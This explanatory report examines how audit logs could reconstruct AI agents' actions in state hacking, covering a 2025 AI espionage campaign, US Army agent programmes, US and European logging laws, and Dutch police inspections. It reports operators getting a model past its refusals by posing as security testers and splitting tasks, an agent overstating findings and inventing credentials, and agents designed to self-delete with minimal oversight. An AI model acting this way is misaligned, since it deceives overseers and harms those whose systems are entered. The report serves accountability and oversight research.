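# Audit logs of AI-driven state hacking and the reconstruction of what the agents did

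## State hacking by AI agents and the questions a later review asks

State hacking is a government's entry into computer systems without their owners' consent. Intelligence services do it to collect secrets, armed forces to disrupt an enemy's equipment, and police forces to gather evidence against suspects. A lawful intrusion requires a warrant, an order or a command approval, each of which covers only certain systems and kinds of action for a set period. Since 2025, states have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can choose and carry out actions on computers. Anyone who later has to establish what an agent did will rely mainly on the audit log, a time-ordered record of actions that someone other than the actor can examine.

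### How an agent carries out an intrusion

An intruder usually starts by finding a way in, such as a flaw in internet-facing software or a stolen password. The first machine is seldom the one the intruder wants, so the intruder moves from system to system, mostly with passwords and keys found along the way. The intruder then carries out the purpose of the operation, which is collection (copying messages, files or databases) or disruption (deleting data or switching equipment off). Finally, the intruder cleans up by removing tools and erasing traces, sometimes leaving a hidden way back in. A careful intruder may damage the target-side logs (the records kept by the entered system), and a reviewer may then have only the intruder's own records as a full account.

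A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that passes it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. The model writes a tool call, a request for a single action such as scanning an address for open services. The harness runs the scan and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Because every command passes through the harness, it is the natural place to keep a trace, the full record of one run, with its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. But if a tool call plants a program on a remote machine and that program goes on acting by itself, the harness may record only the planting.

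Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a detailed public account of state hacking with AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Their harness connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to mostly open-source security-testing tools. To get past the model's training against harmful work, the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences.

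Anthropic's worked examples illustrate how the agent and its human operator divided the work. In one, the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, listing its services, finding a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them, and writing and testing an exploit. The operator needed two to ten minutes to read the findings and approve the attack. In another, the agent worked inside a database for two to six hours. It logged in with stolen credentials, extracted scrambled passwords, created a hidden user account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. The operator spent five to twenty minutes at the end on a review to approve the final choice of data to take. By then the agent had already created the hidden account and downloaded the data.

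Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the operation's tactical work. It inferred that figure from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests to its own models. The company could not see what the operators did with other tools, so the estimate is based on a partial view of the operation.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers of any intrusion must answer three questions: what the operators or their agents did, on whose authority, and against which systems. The first covers the commands they ran, the data they copied, the changes they made and anything they left behind. The second covers who approved each step, under which warrant or order, and whether the approval came before or after the act. The third covers the intended target and every machine the intruder crossed to reach it. Each question needs its own answer, because an operation may reach the right target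 under a valid order and still have passed through a hospital's server that no order mentioned.

The people who ask these questions need different things from the record. Operational lawyers sit with the unit and advise its commander before and during an operation, so they need answers within hours. Inspectors general work for the same department but outside the unit, and tend to review an operation after a complaint or as part of a planned audit. Legislative committees are more likely to want the pattern over a year than the details of one night. Inspectorates check whether a police force followed its own hacking rules. A court may want to know whether a single file came from the suspect's phone and whether anyone could have altered it since. All of these except the lawyers are overseers, bodies outside the operating unit that review its conduct.

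When a reviewer finds a gap in a human team's log, they can ask the operator about it. Operators forget and sometimes lie, but they can usually explain why the team changed course at a particular server. A reviewer can't rely on an AI agent's recollection in the same way, because once a run ends, the model retains nothing of it beyond what the harness has stored. If asked about the run later, the model generates a new answer without remembering what it did.

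The volume of activity is also much larger. At its peak, the 2025 campaign generated thousands of requests, at several operations per second. At two requests per second, ten minutes of activity produces 1,200 requests, far more than a supervisor could read in the ten minutes that approvals took. For many of those requests, the AI, not a human, made a small decision about which service to probe or which password to try.

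Agents also run in parallel. The Chinese group's harness split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate sub-agents, and Anthropic found that each task looked legitimate on its own. The group did this to trick the model into cooperating, but it also makes the logs harder to interpret, because one sub-agent's trace may contain only a routine password check. To see that the check was part of a break-in, a reviewer would need a record linking it to the parent task, and the parent task to an order.

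A human planner who intends to reach a military server normally has some idea of the path, and a lawyer can review it beforehand. An agent works out its path as it goes, from whatever it finds. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, told the news site The Intercept, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" Anderson gave the example of an adversary that had set up its command system in an American water utility, which the agent might take down as well.

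The agents in the 2025 campaign kept structured notes on the services they had discovered, the credentials they had taken and the progress of each attack. The notes were good enough for one operator to hand the work to another, but they would be a poor substitute for a log, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including credentials that did not work. A reviewer who had the notes but not the harness's record of failed logins could count break-ins that never happened.

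### What the public knows of state programmes in 2026

The best-documented programmes belong to US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive operations in computer networks. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, in which about eight to ten soldiers and civilians build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*, the command had 17 mission elements that searched the Defense Department's own network for intruders every day, and its agents had also played the attacker in exercises. By October the task force had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the agents train in a sealed-off test environment, and that humans check and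 retrain them before letting them into the Army's network.

The clearest published demand for a log is for a defensive tool. In August the Army asked industry for the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON, whose agents would read data from network sensors and respond to attacks, such as by blocking traffic or patching a flaw. The solicitation calls for a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Administrators must also be able to set and audit the confidence levels that trigger a response, stop pending higher-tier actions within seconds, and undo the agents' actions. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, with a combined value of $2.6 million, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled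 cybersecurity initiative*.

IRON acts on networks that the Army controls, so an investigator can compare its agents' audit trail with the logs of the machines they touched. This comparison is harder when an agent is offensive and works covertly on other people's machines.

Biddle (2026) revealed ECHOTRIBBLE, the command's programme for such agents, in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, an Intercept report based on documents the command had circulated to potential contractors. The Army wants software that finds its own way through networks and "neutralizes" targets. In a question-and-answer document for vendors, the Army described the programme as mainly offensive and gave disabling or deleting a threat as examples of neutralising it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a requirement on the organisers' website that the tool "must operate with minimal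 human oversight". Stanciuc also found slides from a June event in which the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

Companies sent in 65 white papers, and the organisers picked one bid on 8 October. In the June slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic because the contract was still unwritten in October.

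According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report, the agents would send as little as possible back to the Army and would effectively destroy themselves once the task was complete. Both features help with stealth, since a defender may notice any transmission and may capture any software left behind, but they make it harder for a later review to establish from the surviving records what the agents did, in what order, on whose authority and against which targets. When an agent deletes itself, any log it kept on the target's machine is lost unless it has already sent back a copy. The Army can programme some initial triggers for what and where to attack, and it would still have those instructions, but they record what it intended rather than what the software went on to do. Army Cyber Command did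 not answer The Intercept's questions about safeguards.

Much less is public about the intelligence services. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a claim that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was using one of Anthropic's most capable models to attack foreign systems. According to the same claim, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the agency lost access to the Mythos 5 model later that month, after the White House imposed limits.

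Most of what is known about other states' operations comes from victims and AI companies. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In August, Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack and said it suspected China-linked groups.

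### Whether existing accountability is enough

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, has given the fullest public version of the view that humans remain responsible for the risk. "Right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk," he told a conference in August, adding that the command had not turned any agent loose to assume risk on its own behalf. This follows a sound principle. Armies have always held commanders answerable for units whose every act they could not watch, and Eubank's command fits agents into the same structure by giving each one a human work role and training it to the human standard. In October, Eubank described all current work as having a human in the loop, with daily check-ins between the agent teams and the human team, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. A governance board decides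 which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said that month that none of the agents had strayed so far.

That last assurance is the commander's own, and the agents Eubank described had been working in a sandbox and on the Army's own network. The position is explicitly temporary, as Eubank expects to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents improve. One attraction of the agents is their speed. Eubank said that an agent did in two days work that had taken a support officer six months. Humans will have seen less of the work at first hand as the board releases more tasks.

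Even if the guardrails never changed, knowing who must answer for an operation would not tell a reviewer what happened during it. A general can accept full blame for an intrusion and still be unable to tell a committee which machines it passed through.

Some researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, who do not write on the Army's behalf, doubt that the existing rules fit AI agents. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) argue that those rules assume a human decision-maker, or at most a narrow tool under direct supervision. They see no settled way to attribute responsibility for what an agent does by itself. They also treat supervision as an open design problem, because having humans verify every action removes the speed advantage, while verifying too rarely lets errors build up unseen. A good log would not solve this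 problem, because reading it afterwards prevents nothing, but it would let reviewers find errors that supervision missed.

In *AI-Cyber Operations*, published by Just Security in August 2026, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls for safeguards beyond those now in place. The article followed a series of accidental break-ins by AI agents during company and government testing, rather than state operations. Bearman argues that the same failures in an agent ordered to attack could do far more harm, up to military escalation. His proposals include testing agents on simulated networks, having the means to shut them down, and keeping "detailed, timely, and tamper-proof logging" to allow prompt review of incidents and provide a basis for accountability. He also proposes notifying five sets of congressional committees when an operation exceeds its scope.

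Requiring "tamper-proof" records is probably unrealistic. Engineers more often aim for tamper-evident records, in which a later change can be detected even if nobody could prevent it. The larger limit is that Bearman wrote the list for private companies that would hack foreign criminal groups under a presidential memorandum of August 2026. ECHOTRIBBLE is the Army's own programme, so the list doesn't cover it. A duty to log what its agents do would have to come from the contract, as it does for IRON, or from the laws that already govern state hacking.

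## What hacking laws require to be recorded

Laws on state hacking impose three separate duties, and meeting one does not meet the others. An agency may have to record in writing who authorised an intrusion, against what and for how long. It may have to log what the intruder did on each machine, so that a reviewer can see it. It may also have to notify someone, such as a judge, a legislative committee or the owner of the computer. A minister's signed order and a later report telling a committee that the operation had succeeded could satisfy the first and third duties without naming the machines that an agent passed through.

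US law on military and intelligence hacking deals mainly with authorisation and notice. The clearest duties to log actions come from European rules for the police.

### Approval and notice in US military and intelligence law

The most demanding approval rule applies to covert action, which US law defines as activity to influence conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to determine first, in a written "finding", that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time for that, officials must record the decision as the president makes it and turn the record into a finding within 48 hours. Outside such emergencies, a finding may not authorise an action "which already has occurred". The finding must also list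 every agency that will take a significant part and state whether any outside party will.

A reviewer of a covert hack would therefore have a dated document to compare with the agency's conduct, but might have no record of the conduct itself. The section does require the president to "maintain" a list of the members of Congress who received the finding and the date each received it, along with any written reasons for keeping it from the rest.

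Subject to the protection of sources and methods, agencies must give the intelligence committees "any information or material concerning covert actions" that a committee requests and the agency holds. If the only log had disappeared with a self-deleting agent, the agency would have nothing to hand over, and it would not have broken this section of the law by failing to keep a copy.

Most state hacking needs no finding. The definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, such as ordinary espionage by the National Security Agency. It also excludes traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress extended that exception to secret military hacking. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (section 394 of title 10), a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity".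 The president or the secretary of defense must authorise such an operation, but the section does not specify the form or contents of the authorisation. ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned offensive agent, would most likely operate under this section.

Section 3091 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* still requires the president to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including espionage. The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and the steps taken to correct it. Section 3092 places a similar duty on agency heads for activities other than covert action. The committees have no veto over these activities. An agency also can't report a break-in by its own AI agent if nobody there has noticed it.

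For military operations, the main duty to notify is in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 395*. The secretary of defense must send the congressional defense committees written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it. An operation is sensitive if the armed forces carry it out to achieve an effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in open hostilities, and it carries certain risks, such as a medium or high estimate of collateral effects or probability of political retaliation. The secretary may also choose to treat an operation as sensitive.

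Staff can judge most of those risks from the plan. But an operation is also sensitive if it actually results in medium or high collateral effects, and staff can apply that test only if they know what the agent did beyond its target. If an agent disabled part of a water utility on its way to a military server and nobody noticed, the operation could go unreported even though the statute covers it.

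It can also be hard to tell when the 48 hours start, because they run from the end of the operation. A human team usually knows when it has finished. But Section 395 does not address whether an operation using self-copying software, like that in the Army's June slides, ends when the target goes down or when the last copy stops running, so the commander would have to decide.

Section 396 of the same title deals with cyber weapons. The secretary must report the use of an approved weapon within 48 hours and send the committees the combined results of legal reviews every quarter. Those reviews examine whether a capability complies with international law. If an agent writes a new exploit during an operation, after lawyers have approved the agent itself, it is unclear from the text whether the exploit is a separate capability that needs its own review. Sections 395 and 396 both exempt covert action,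 as well as training exercises to which every affected country has consented.

### Whether US law demands a log of military hacking

The most likely place for Congress to require a log of military hacking is the law on its regular briefings, *Title 10—Armed Forces § 484* of the U.S. Code. It requires a briefing every quarter on "all offensive and significant defensive military operations in cyberspace". This covers more than the 48-hour notice does, because it includes low-risk offensive operations. The briefings must describe each command's operations, changes in legal authority, the main operational challenges and the readiness of the forces. The briefers must leave behind an unclassified memorandum and a "classified placemat", a summary sheet that could cover a quarter in which agents took many thousands of actions. Staff would need some kind of record to prepare the sheet, but the section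 does not specify one.

Congress now writes most of its rules for military AI in the annual defence authorisation acts, so they are the other obvious place to look for a logging requirement. The closest wording is in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which became law in December 2025. It gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a policy that includes "standards for governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring" of AI systems. The clause says the purpose of these standards is to protect the systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which suggests that they don't require an audit log of an agent's actions. The threats that the section lists include tampering with models, stealing them, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads.

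Congress was thus concerned with outsiders attacking the military's AI. The department could still include action logs in its standards, and would have good reason to, because a log may show that an enemy has hijacked an agent. But it could also satisfy the section with records of who changed the model's software. A neighbouring provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers security requirements for the AI technologies the department buys.

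The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) surveys selected parts of the act, and none of the provisions it covers requires a record of what an AI agent does when used on a real target. One section creates a team to assess AI models for performance, security and compliance with the Defense Department's ethical principles. Another sets up isolated environments for experiments. A section for the intelligence agencies calls for testing standards that cover qualities such as accountability and lawfulness. These provisions could improve an agent before anyone uses it on a real target.

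By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next year's act, but Congress had not finished it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A Senate bill, as introduced, lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the model behaviours that should concern the department, but it is not law. Even if Congress passed it, recognising that behaviour would require a record of the agent's actions.

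None of these public statutes expressly requires a log of the actions taken in military cyber operations. General federal records law requires agencies to document their essential transactions, but it does not specify what they must record about an intrusion. Congress has been more specific about searches of certain foreign-intelligence databases for information about Americans, where agencies must record the search terms.

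The armed forces may well keep detailed logs under internal or classified orders. One reason to rely on such orders is that a unit can adapt them to new tools faster than Congress can amend a statute, but a department can also withdraw them. Section 395 requires the secretary to give Congress two weeks' warning before changing the procedures for notifying it, but it does not require this warning for changes to a unit's logging rules. Presidential policy can change quickly too. In June 2026 a new national security memorandum on AI replaced the Biden administration's, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

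### Remote searches under a US warrant

In the United States, the warrant process creates a record of police hacking. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge issue a warrant to search a computer remotely when someone has used technical means to hide its location. A judge may also issue one in some investigations of computers that hackers have damaged in five or more judicial districts. The warrant must identify what the officer may search and seize, and it allows at most 14 days for the seizure or copying.

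After a search, Rule 41 requires the officer to write on the warrant "the exact date and time it was executed" and return it to the judge with an inventory. The officer must also make reasonable efforts to deliver a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the person whose property was searched or whose information was copied. A judge can delay this notice where a statute allows it. The rule covers authorisation and notice, and the returned warrant and inventory record a small part of what happened in the search.

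The size of the required record depends on the inventory, which for electronic searches "may be limited to describing the physical storage media that were seized or copied". That makes sense when officers seize a computer, because they can still examine it later. In a remote search, the computer stays with its owner and its contents keep changing. An inventory could correctly describe a laptop's disk but leave out the folders an agent opened, the passwords it tried and the settings it changed. A defendant can ask the court to suppress evidence from an unlawful search, but would need some other record to show that the agent went beyond the warrant.

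### The 2026 memorandum on private companies

The private hacking programme that Bearman discussed dates from 12 August 2026 and lets vetted US companies act on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security in charge. They must "review every cyber operations package and provide written approval and direction" before a company acts. They may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum also calls for standard templates for choosing targets and preparing operations, so a reviewer should at least find the approvals in a consistent form.

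The programme also has fairly strong reporting rules. Companies must keep the National Coordination Center, which runs the programme, "fully apprised" of their operational activities. A company that discovers activity beyond the approved limits, such as the accidental targeting of a computer in the United States, must stop the operation and notify the center immediately. It must also limit the information about Americans that it keeps and shares, a process called minimisation. The center then informs the Justice Department. The directors must report on the whole programme to two White House officials within 180 days and every year after that. The published text does not require a report to Congress.

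The memorandum's public text contains no clause on logging a company's actions or on how long to keep the records. Those rules may be in its classified annex or in the operating procedures that the directors had 60 days to write. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to wait for those detailed standards, expected in mid-October. CSIS's early analysis, *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, also found that the memorandum lacked key details.

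The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, as Bearman pointed out in Just Security. The word "discovers" matters a great deal when an agent does the hacking. A human hacker who reaches a hospital's server by mistake may notice and stop. An agent may continue, and the company will discover the breach only if it monitors the agent's tool calls or reads the log later. A company that keeps poor logs would therefore discover, and have to report, fewer breaches.

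The financial penalty could make that problem worse. The memorandum lets the two departments demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds and reports its agent's errors might then face more risk than a careless one. The operating procedures could correct this by making a missing log itself a breach of contract.

### European duties to log actions

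Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires police to log their actions when they hack a device, much as a Dutch decree does. Section 100a(6) applies when investigators plant software on a device to intercept communications, and section 100b extends the same rule to a wider secret search of the device. For each use, the police must record the name of the technical means, the time, the details that identify the system, the information needed to establish which data they collected, the unit responsible, and any changes to the system that are more than fleeting ("nicht nur flüchtig").

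This covers much of what a reviewer needs to know about actions and targets. It also should not soon be out of date, because it names the facts to record without specifying the technology. But the drafters were thinking of known software on a known device. If an agent passed through four machines on its way to a suspect's phone, the safest reading would be that each machine needs its own entry. It is less clear whether failed attempts to enter a system must be recorded, since they may not change or collect anything.

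Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies more widely, to police data systems in general. It requires logs of "collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure including transfers, combination and erasure" of personal data. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish "the justification, date and time" and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data. Police must show the logs to the data protection authority on request.

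The directive is about personal data, so it would produce an uneven record of an intrusion. It would require a log entry when an agent read a suspect's messages, but might not when the agent changed a firewall setting. It also doesn't cover national security work, which lies outside EU law, so intelligence services need not follow it.

The United Kingdom copied Article 25 into its Data Protection Act 2018 while still an EU member. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement for these logs to show a justification. The government argued that an officer who looks up a record improperly is unlikely to enter an honest reason. The logs must still show the date and time and, where possible, who accessed the data.

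That argument is fair for people but weaker for agents. An agent consults data because someone gave it a task, and software can automatically attach that task and the warrant behind it to every log entry. A British force that follows only the amended Act could leave this link out. A reviewer would then know when the agent opened a file but would have to work out for which investigation.

Hacking by the British state comes under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which calls it equipment interference. An intelligence agency or police force needs a warrant that describes the equipment and the conduct it permits. Except in urgent cases, an independent judicial commissioner must approve the warrant before it takes effect. The Act's code of practice requires agencies to keep their applications, warrants and renewals for inspection, along with an account of the interference they carried out. This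 goes beyond the American military statutes, but it leaves open how detailed the account must be. An inspector used to human operations might accept a one-page summary. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner tells an affected person about a serious error only when that is in the public interest.

Of the laws covered here, only the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs because a system uses AI. Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

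Few state hacking agents are likely to fall under these articles. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively "military, defence or national security purposes", which exempts armies and intelligence services. It covers police, but only for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. The list does not include breaking into a device, so the logging duty would probably not apply to an agent that only entered a phone and copied its contents. It could apply if the agent also assessed how reliable those contents were as evidence.

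The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed police uses.

### Filling in the record when an agent acted

Many of these provisions assume that a person did the hacking. Rule 41 requires an officer who was "present" to prepare and verify the inventory, normally in front of a witness. The EU directive requires a record of who consulted the data and why. The German rule is easier to apply to an agent because it requires the record to name the unit rather than an individual.

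A form designed for people could be misleading when an AI agent carries out the hacking. If an agency entered the supervising officer's name against every action, the record would suggest that the officer chose thousands of commands they never saw. If it entered only the agent's name, a court would have nobody to question. It would be better to record separately who assigned the task, who approved a step and which software carried it out. The entries below are one way to do that under the existing provisions.

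| Provision | What it assumes | What an agency could enter for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 41, time of the search | An officer carries out the search at a definite time | Start and end of the run, and the time of entry to each machine |
| Rule 41, inventory | An officer is present and checks what was taken | A file list from the harness, with the name of the officer who checked it and when |
| EU directive, Article 25 | A person consults data for a reason | The person who assigned the task, the run's identifier, and the task and warrant |
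| German Code, section 100a(6) | A unit uses a known tool on a known system | The unit, the versions of the model and harness, and every system entered with its lasting changes |
| Section 395, notice to Congress | Staff know the effects of a finished operation | Effects outside the target, and any copies of the agent still running |
| White House memorandum, duty to stop | Someone at the company notices a breach | Times of the breach, its discovery and the agent's last action |

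Suppose a federal officer with a Rule 41 warrant starts an agent at 9 p.m. to copy messages from a computer whose location is hidden. On the computer, the agent finds a password for the owner's online backup, and it opens the backup at 2:14 a.m. The officer writes 9 p.m. on the warrant and lists one computer in the inventory. The return looks regular, but the warrant may not cover the backup, and Rule 41 limits searches to between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. local time unless the judge has agreed to other hours.

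A useful entry for 2.14 a.m. would record the agent's command, the address of the backup server, the warrant number and the name of the officer who assigned the task. It would also have a field for human approval. If nobody approved the step, the agency should leave that field blank rather than fill in the officer's name.

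## How Dutch police hacking logs fared under inspection

The Netherlands has probably provided the fullest public test of a legal duty to log state hacking. Since 1 March 2019, the Computer Crime Act III has let police secretly and remotely enter a phone or computer that a suspect uses. A public prosecutor must order each intrusion, with permission from an investigating judge, and a single unit, the Digital Intrusion Team (DIGIT), carries it out. For the first four years, the national inspectorate for justice and security, which is independent of the police, checked every case against the logs and published its findings.

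The hackers in these cases were people, and the inspection reports do not deal with AI agents, so their findings apply only in part. An agent has no keyboard to record. Inspectors filled gaps in the logs by interviewing DIGIT's staff, but they can't do that with an agent. Recorders can still fail when an agent does the hacking, though, and an agency may still depend on a tool that only its supplier understands.

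### What the decree requires

The logging rules are in a 2018 decree, the *Besluit onderzoek in een geautomatiseerd werk*. Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2021*, the inspectorate's report on police hacking in 2021, explains them. Article 5 of the decree requires continuous, automatic logging while the police carry out an order. The logs must cover the officers' actions, access to the hacking tool, the data collected, and how the "technical infrastructure" on which the police store those data functions.

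For logging officers' actions, the decree's explanatory note mentions recordings of the screen and keystrokes, the traffic between police systems and the target device, and the scripts and software versions used. The duty to log begins with the preparations, before anyone enters the device. Separate system logs cover access to the tool and faults in the infrastructure.

Where automatic logging is impossible, officers may record their actions manually in a journal of the operation, which also covers agreements and the course of events. The journal is an internal document that need not go into the case file. Officers also write sworn reports of what they did, based on the journal.

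Article 6 requires the police to be able to establish, during an operation and afterwards, whether an irregularity has affected the reliability or integrity of the data. Article 7 requires that nobody be able to change the contents of the logs, and it allows only officials chosen by the chief of police to open them. The government told parliament that this excluded members of the hacking team. The same separation would stop an AI agent from editing the record of its own run.

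### Incomplete logs in 2019 and 2020

DIGIT used its new hacking power in eight cases in 2019, under 17 orders. According to Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2019*, the logs of the officers' actions were incomplete in all eight. Inspectors still reconstructed most of the actions from the surviving logs, other documents and conversations with the team. They also watched one investigation live. They found no sign that the police had exceeded an order but could not establish whether an irregularity had affected the reliability of the data.

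The inspectorate made allowances for a new team in its first year but was more critical of 2020, when DIGIT worked on 14 cases. Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2020* reports incomplete logs in every case in which officers had investigated a device. The screen recorder had malfunctioned all year, and officers had done some of the work on systems that recorded neither their screens nor their keystrokes. The police had no regular check that would have revealed the missing records. A better recorder would not have captured the work on those unrecorded systems, and an AI agent could leave a similar gap by starting a program that runs outside its harness.

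Four times in 2020, the police entered a device whose unique identifier did not match the one in the order. They noticed two of these errors immediately, told the prosecutor and did not investigate the devices. Inspectors discovered the other two only after the operations had ended, when officers had already investigated both devices and recorded data from them. The data showed that the suspects did use these devices, but the police had still acted outside the orders, and the prosecution might not be able to use the data.

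In 2020, DIGIT took data from a device whose identifier was not in the hacking order. It destroyed the data in 2021 on a prosecutor's instruction, but a backup remained until Inspectie JenV pointed it out.

The logs also did not continuously record a device's location, although a phone can cross a border during an operation and some orders allow officers to record conversations only in certain places. For a few actions in 2020, inspectors could not tell whether the police had permission. The police objected to this finding in Inspectie JenV's *Wederhoortabel bij ‘Verslag toezicht hackbevoegdheid politie 2020’*, a table of their comments on the draft report and the inspectors' replies. They argued that an intrusion abroad does not always need permission in advance, and that they had other ways of locating a device. The inspectors kept the finding because DIGIT's own records did not show where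 some of the actions had taken place.

### Better logs in 2021 and 2022

DIGIT had orders in 28 cases in 2021. The screen recordings still had gaps in the first half of the year, but technical repairs then fixed most of them. Inspectors could reconstruct all the investigative actions, apart from a few small gaps, by combining the logs with the journal.

That was enough to reveal some fairly minor breaches. In one case, officers started a sound recording as a test before the order for it arrived later that day. In another, the logs showed that a DIGIT employee not assigned to the case had twice carried out investigative actions. In a third, a prosecutor had shortened an order, but DIGIT received the change only after the new end date, and officers had kept working in the meantime. They left the extra data out of the final handover to the detectives but had already included it in an interim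 one.

None of the records would have been reliable enough alone. Keystroke recordings were complete in only one case, although the inspectors thought they added nothing useful in most of the others. Officers who worked manually, without a dedicated tool, did not record which scripts they had run, so Inspectie JenV could not check the versions or what the scripts had done. This gap would be much more serious for an agent that writes new scripts as it works.

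The journal had improved a lot since 2020, but it did not always match the system logs. Officers relied on it for their sworn reports, so its errors could end up there too. Some sworn reports were not entirely correct about the measures officers had taken or how they had worked, though the inspectors did not allege deceit.

The prosecutor responsible for DIGIT had also told the team to put as little as possible in the sworn reports and as much as possible in the journal. This was meant to keep police methods secret, a legitimate concern when the same technique may be needed in the next case. But the fuller account could then stay outside the case file, and a defence lawyer with only a short sworn report would have little chance of noticing an error carried over from the journal.

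DIGIT reported no irregularities in 2021. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because DIGIT had only a draft definition of an irregularity and had not worked out which events would count. The definition focused on faults in the technical infrastructure, so it could miss procedural mistakes. The police replied that the law did not require an exhaustive list. The inspectors thought a few events might have qualified, but found no sign that these had affected the reliability of the data.

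In 2022, the number of cases rose to 31. Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2022* describes more missing recordings in the first months, after which DIGIT added a second recorder that used different technology. The recordings were complete for the rest of the year. By then there were so many that inspectors considered them poorly suited to finding irregularities unless someone already knew where to look. The police still could not meet the requirements of Article 6 with these recordings alone.

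The inspectors explained that the police had mostly logged whatever their systems could record by default. They recommended designing the logs to reveal the irregularities the police needed to detect. This advice applies equally to AI agents. A harness produces text, which is much easier to search than video, but a reviewer still has to know what to search for.

Officers still were not recording which versions of their scripts they had used. The system logs showed that some officers had taken part in investigative actions without being named in either the journal or the sworn report. The inspectorate concluded that, after four years, the police were still not doing enough to follow several of the rules.

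### The supplier's access to the hacking tool

Much of the hacking depended on commercial software. DIGIT used it in 10 of the 14 cases in 2020. In 2021, DIGIT had an order for a commercial tool in 23 of the 28 cases, and officers used the tool to investigate devices in 15. The software broke into devices and collected data from them. It was a "black box" to both the police and the inspectors, who could see the results but did not know exactly how it worked.

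The software ran on servers that the supplier managed and could log in to remotely. The contract allowed the supplier to log in only with police permission, and Inspectie JenV saw examples of the police giving it. But the police had no technical means of checking or limiting the supplier's access. The supplier's maintenance could also change how the tool worked during an operation.

This left a large gap in the record. A complete screen recording could show what an officer had told the tool to do, but not everything the tool then did on the phone. The collected data also stayed on supplier-managed servers for a considerable time before reaching the police's own protected storage. Inspectors found no sign that anyone could change the data once it was in that storage, but the police could not guarantee that the supplier had not read or altered it before then.

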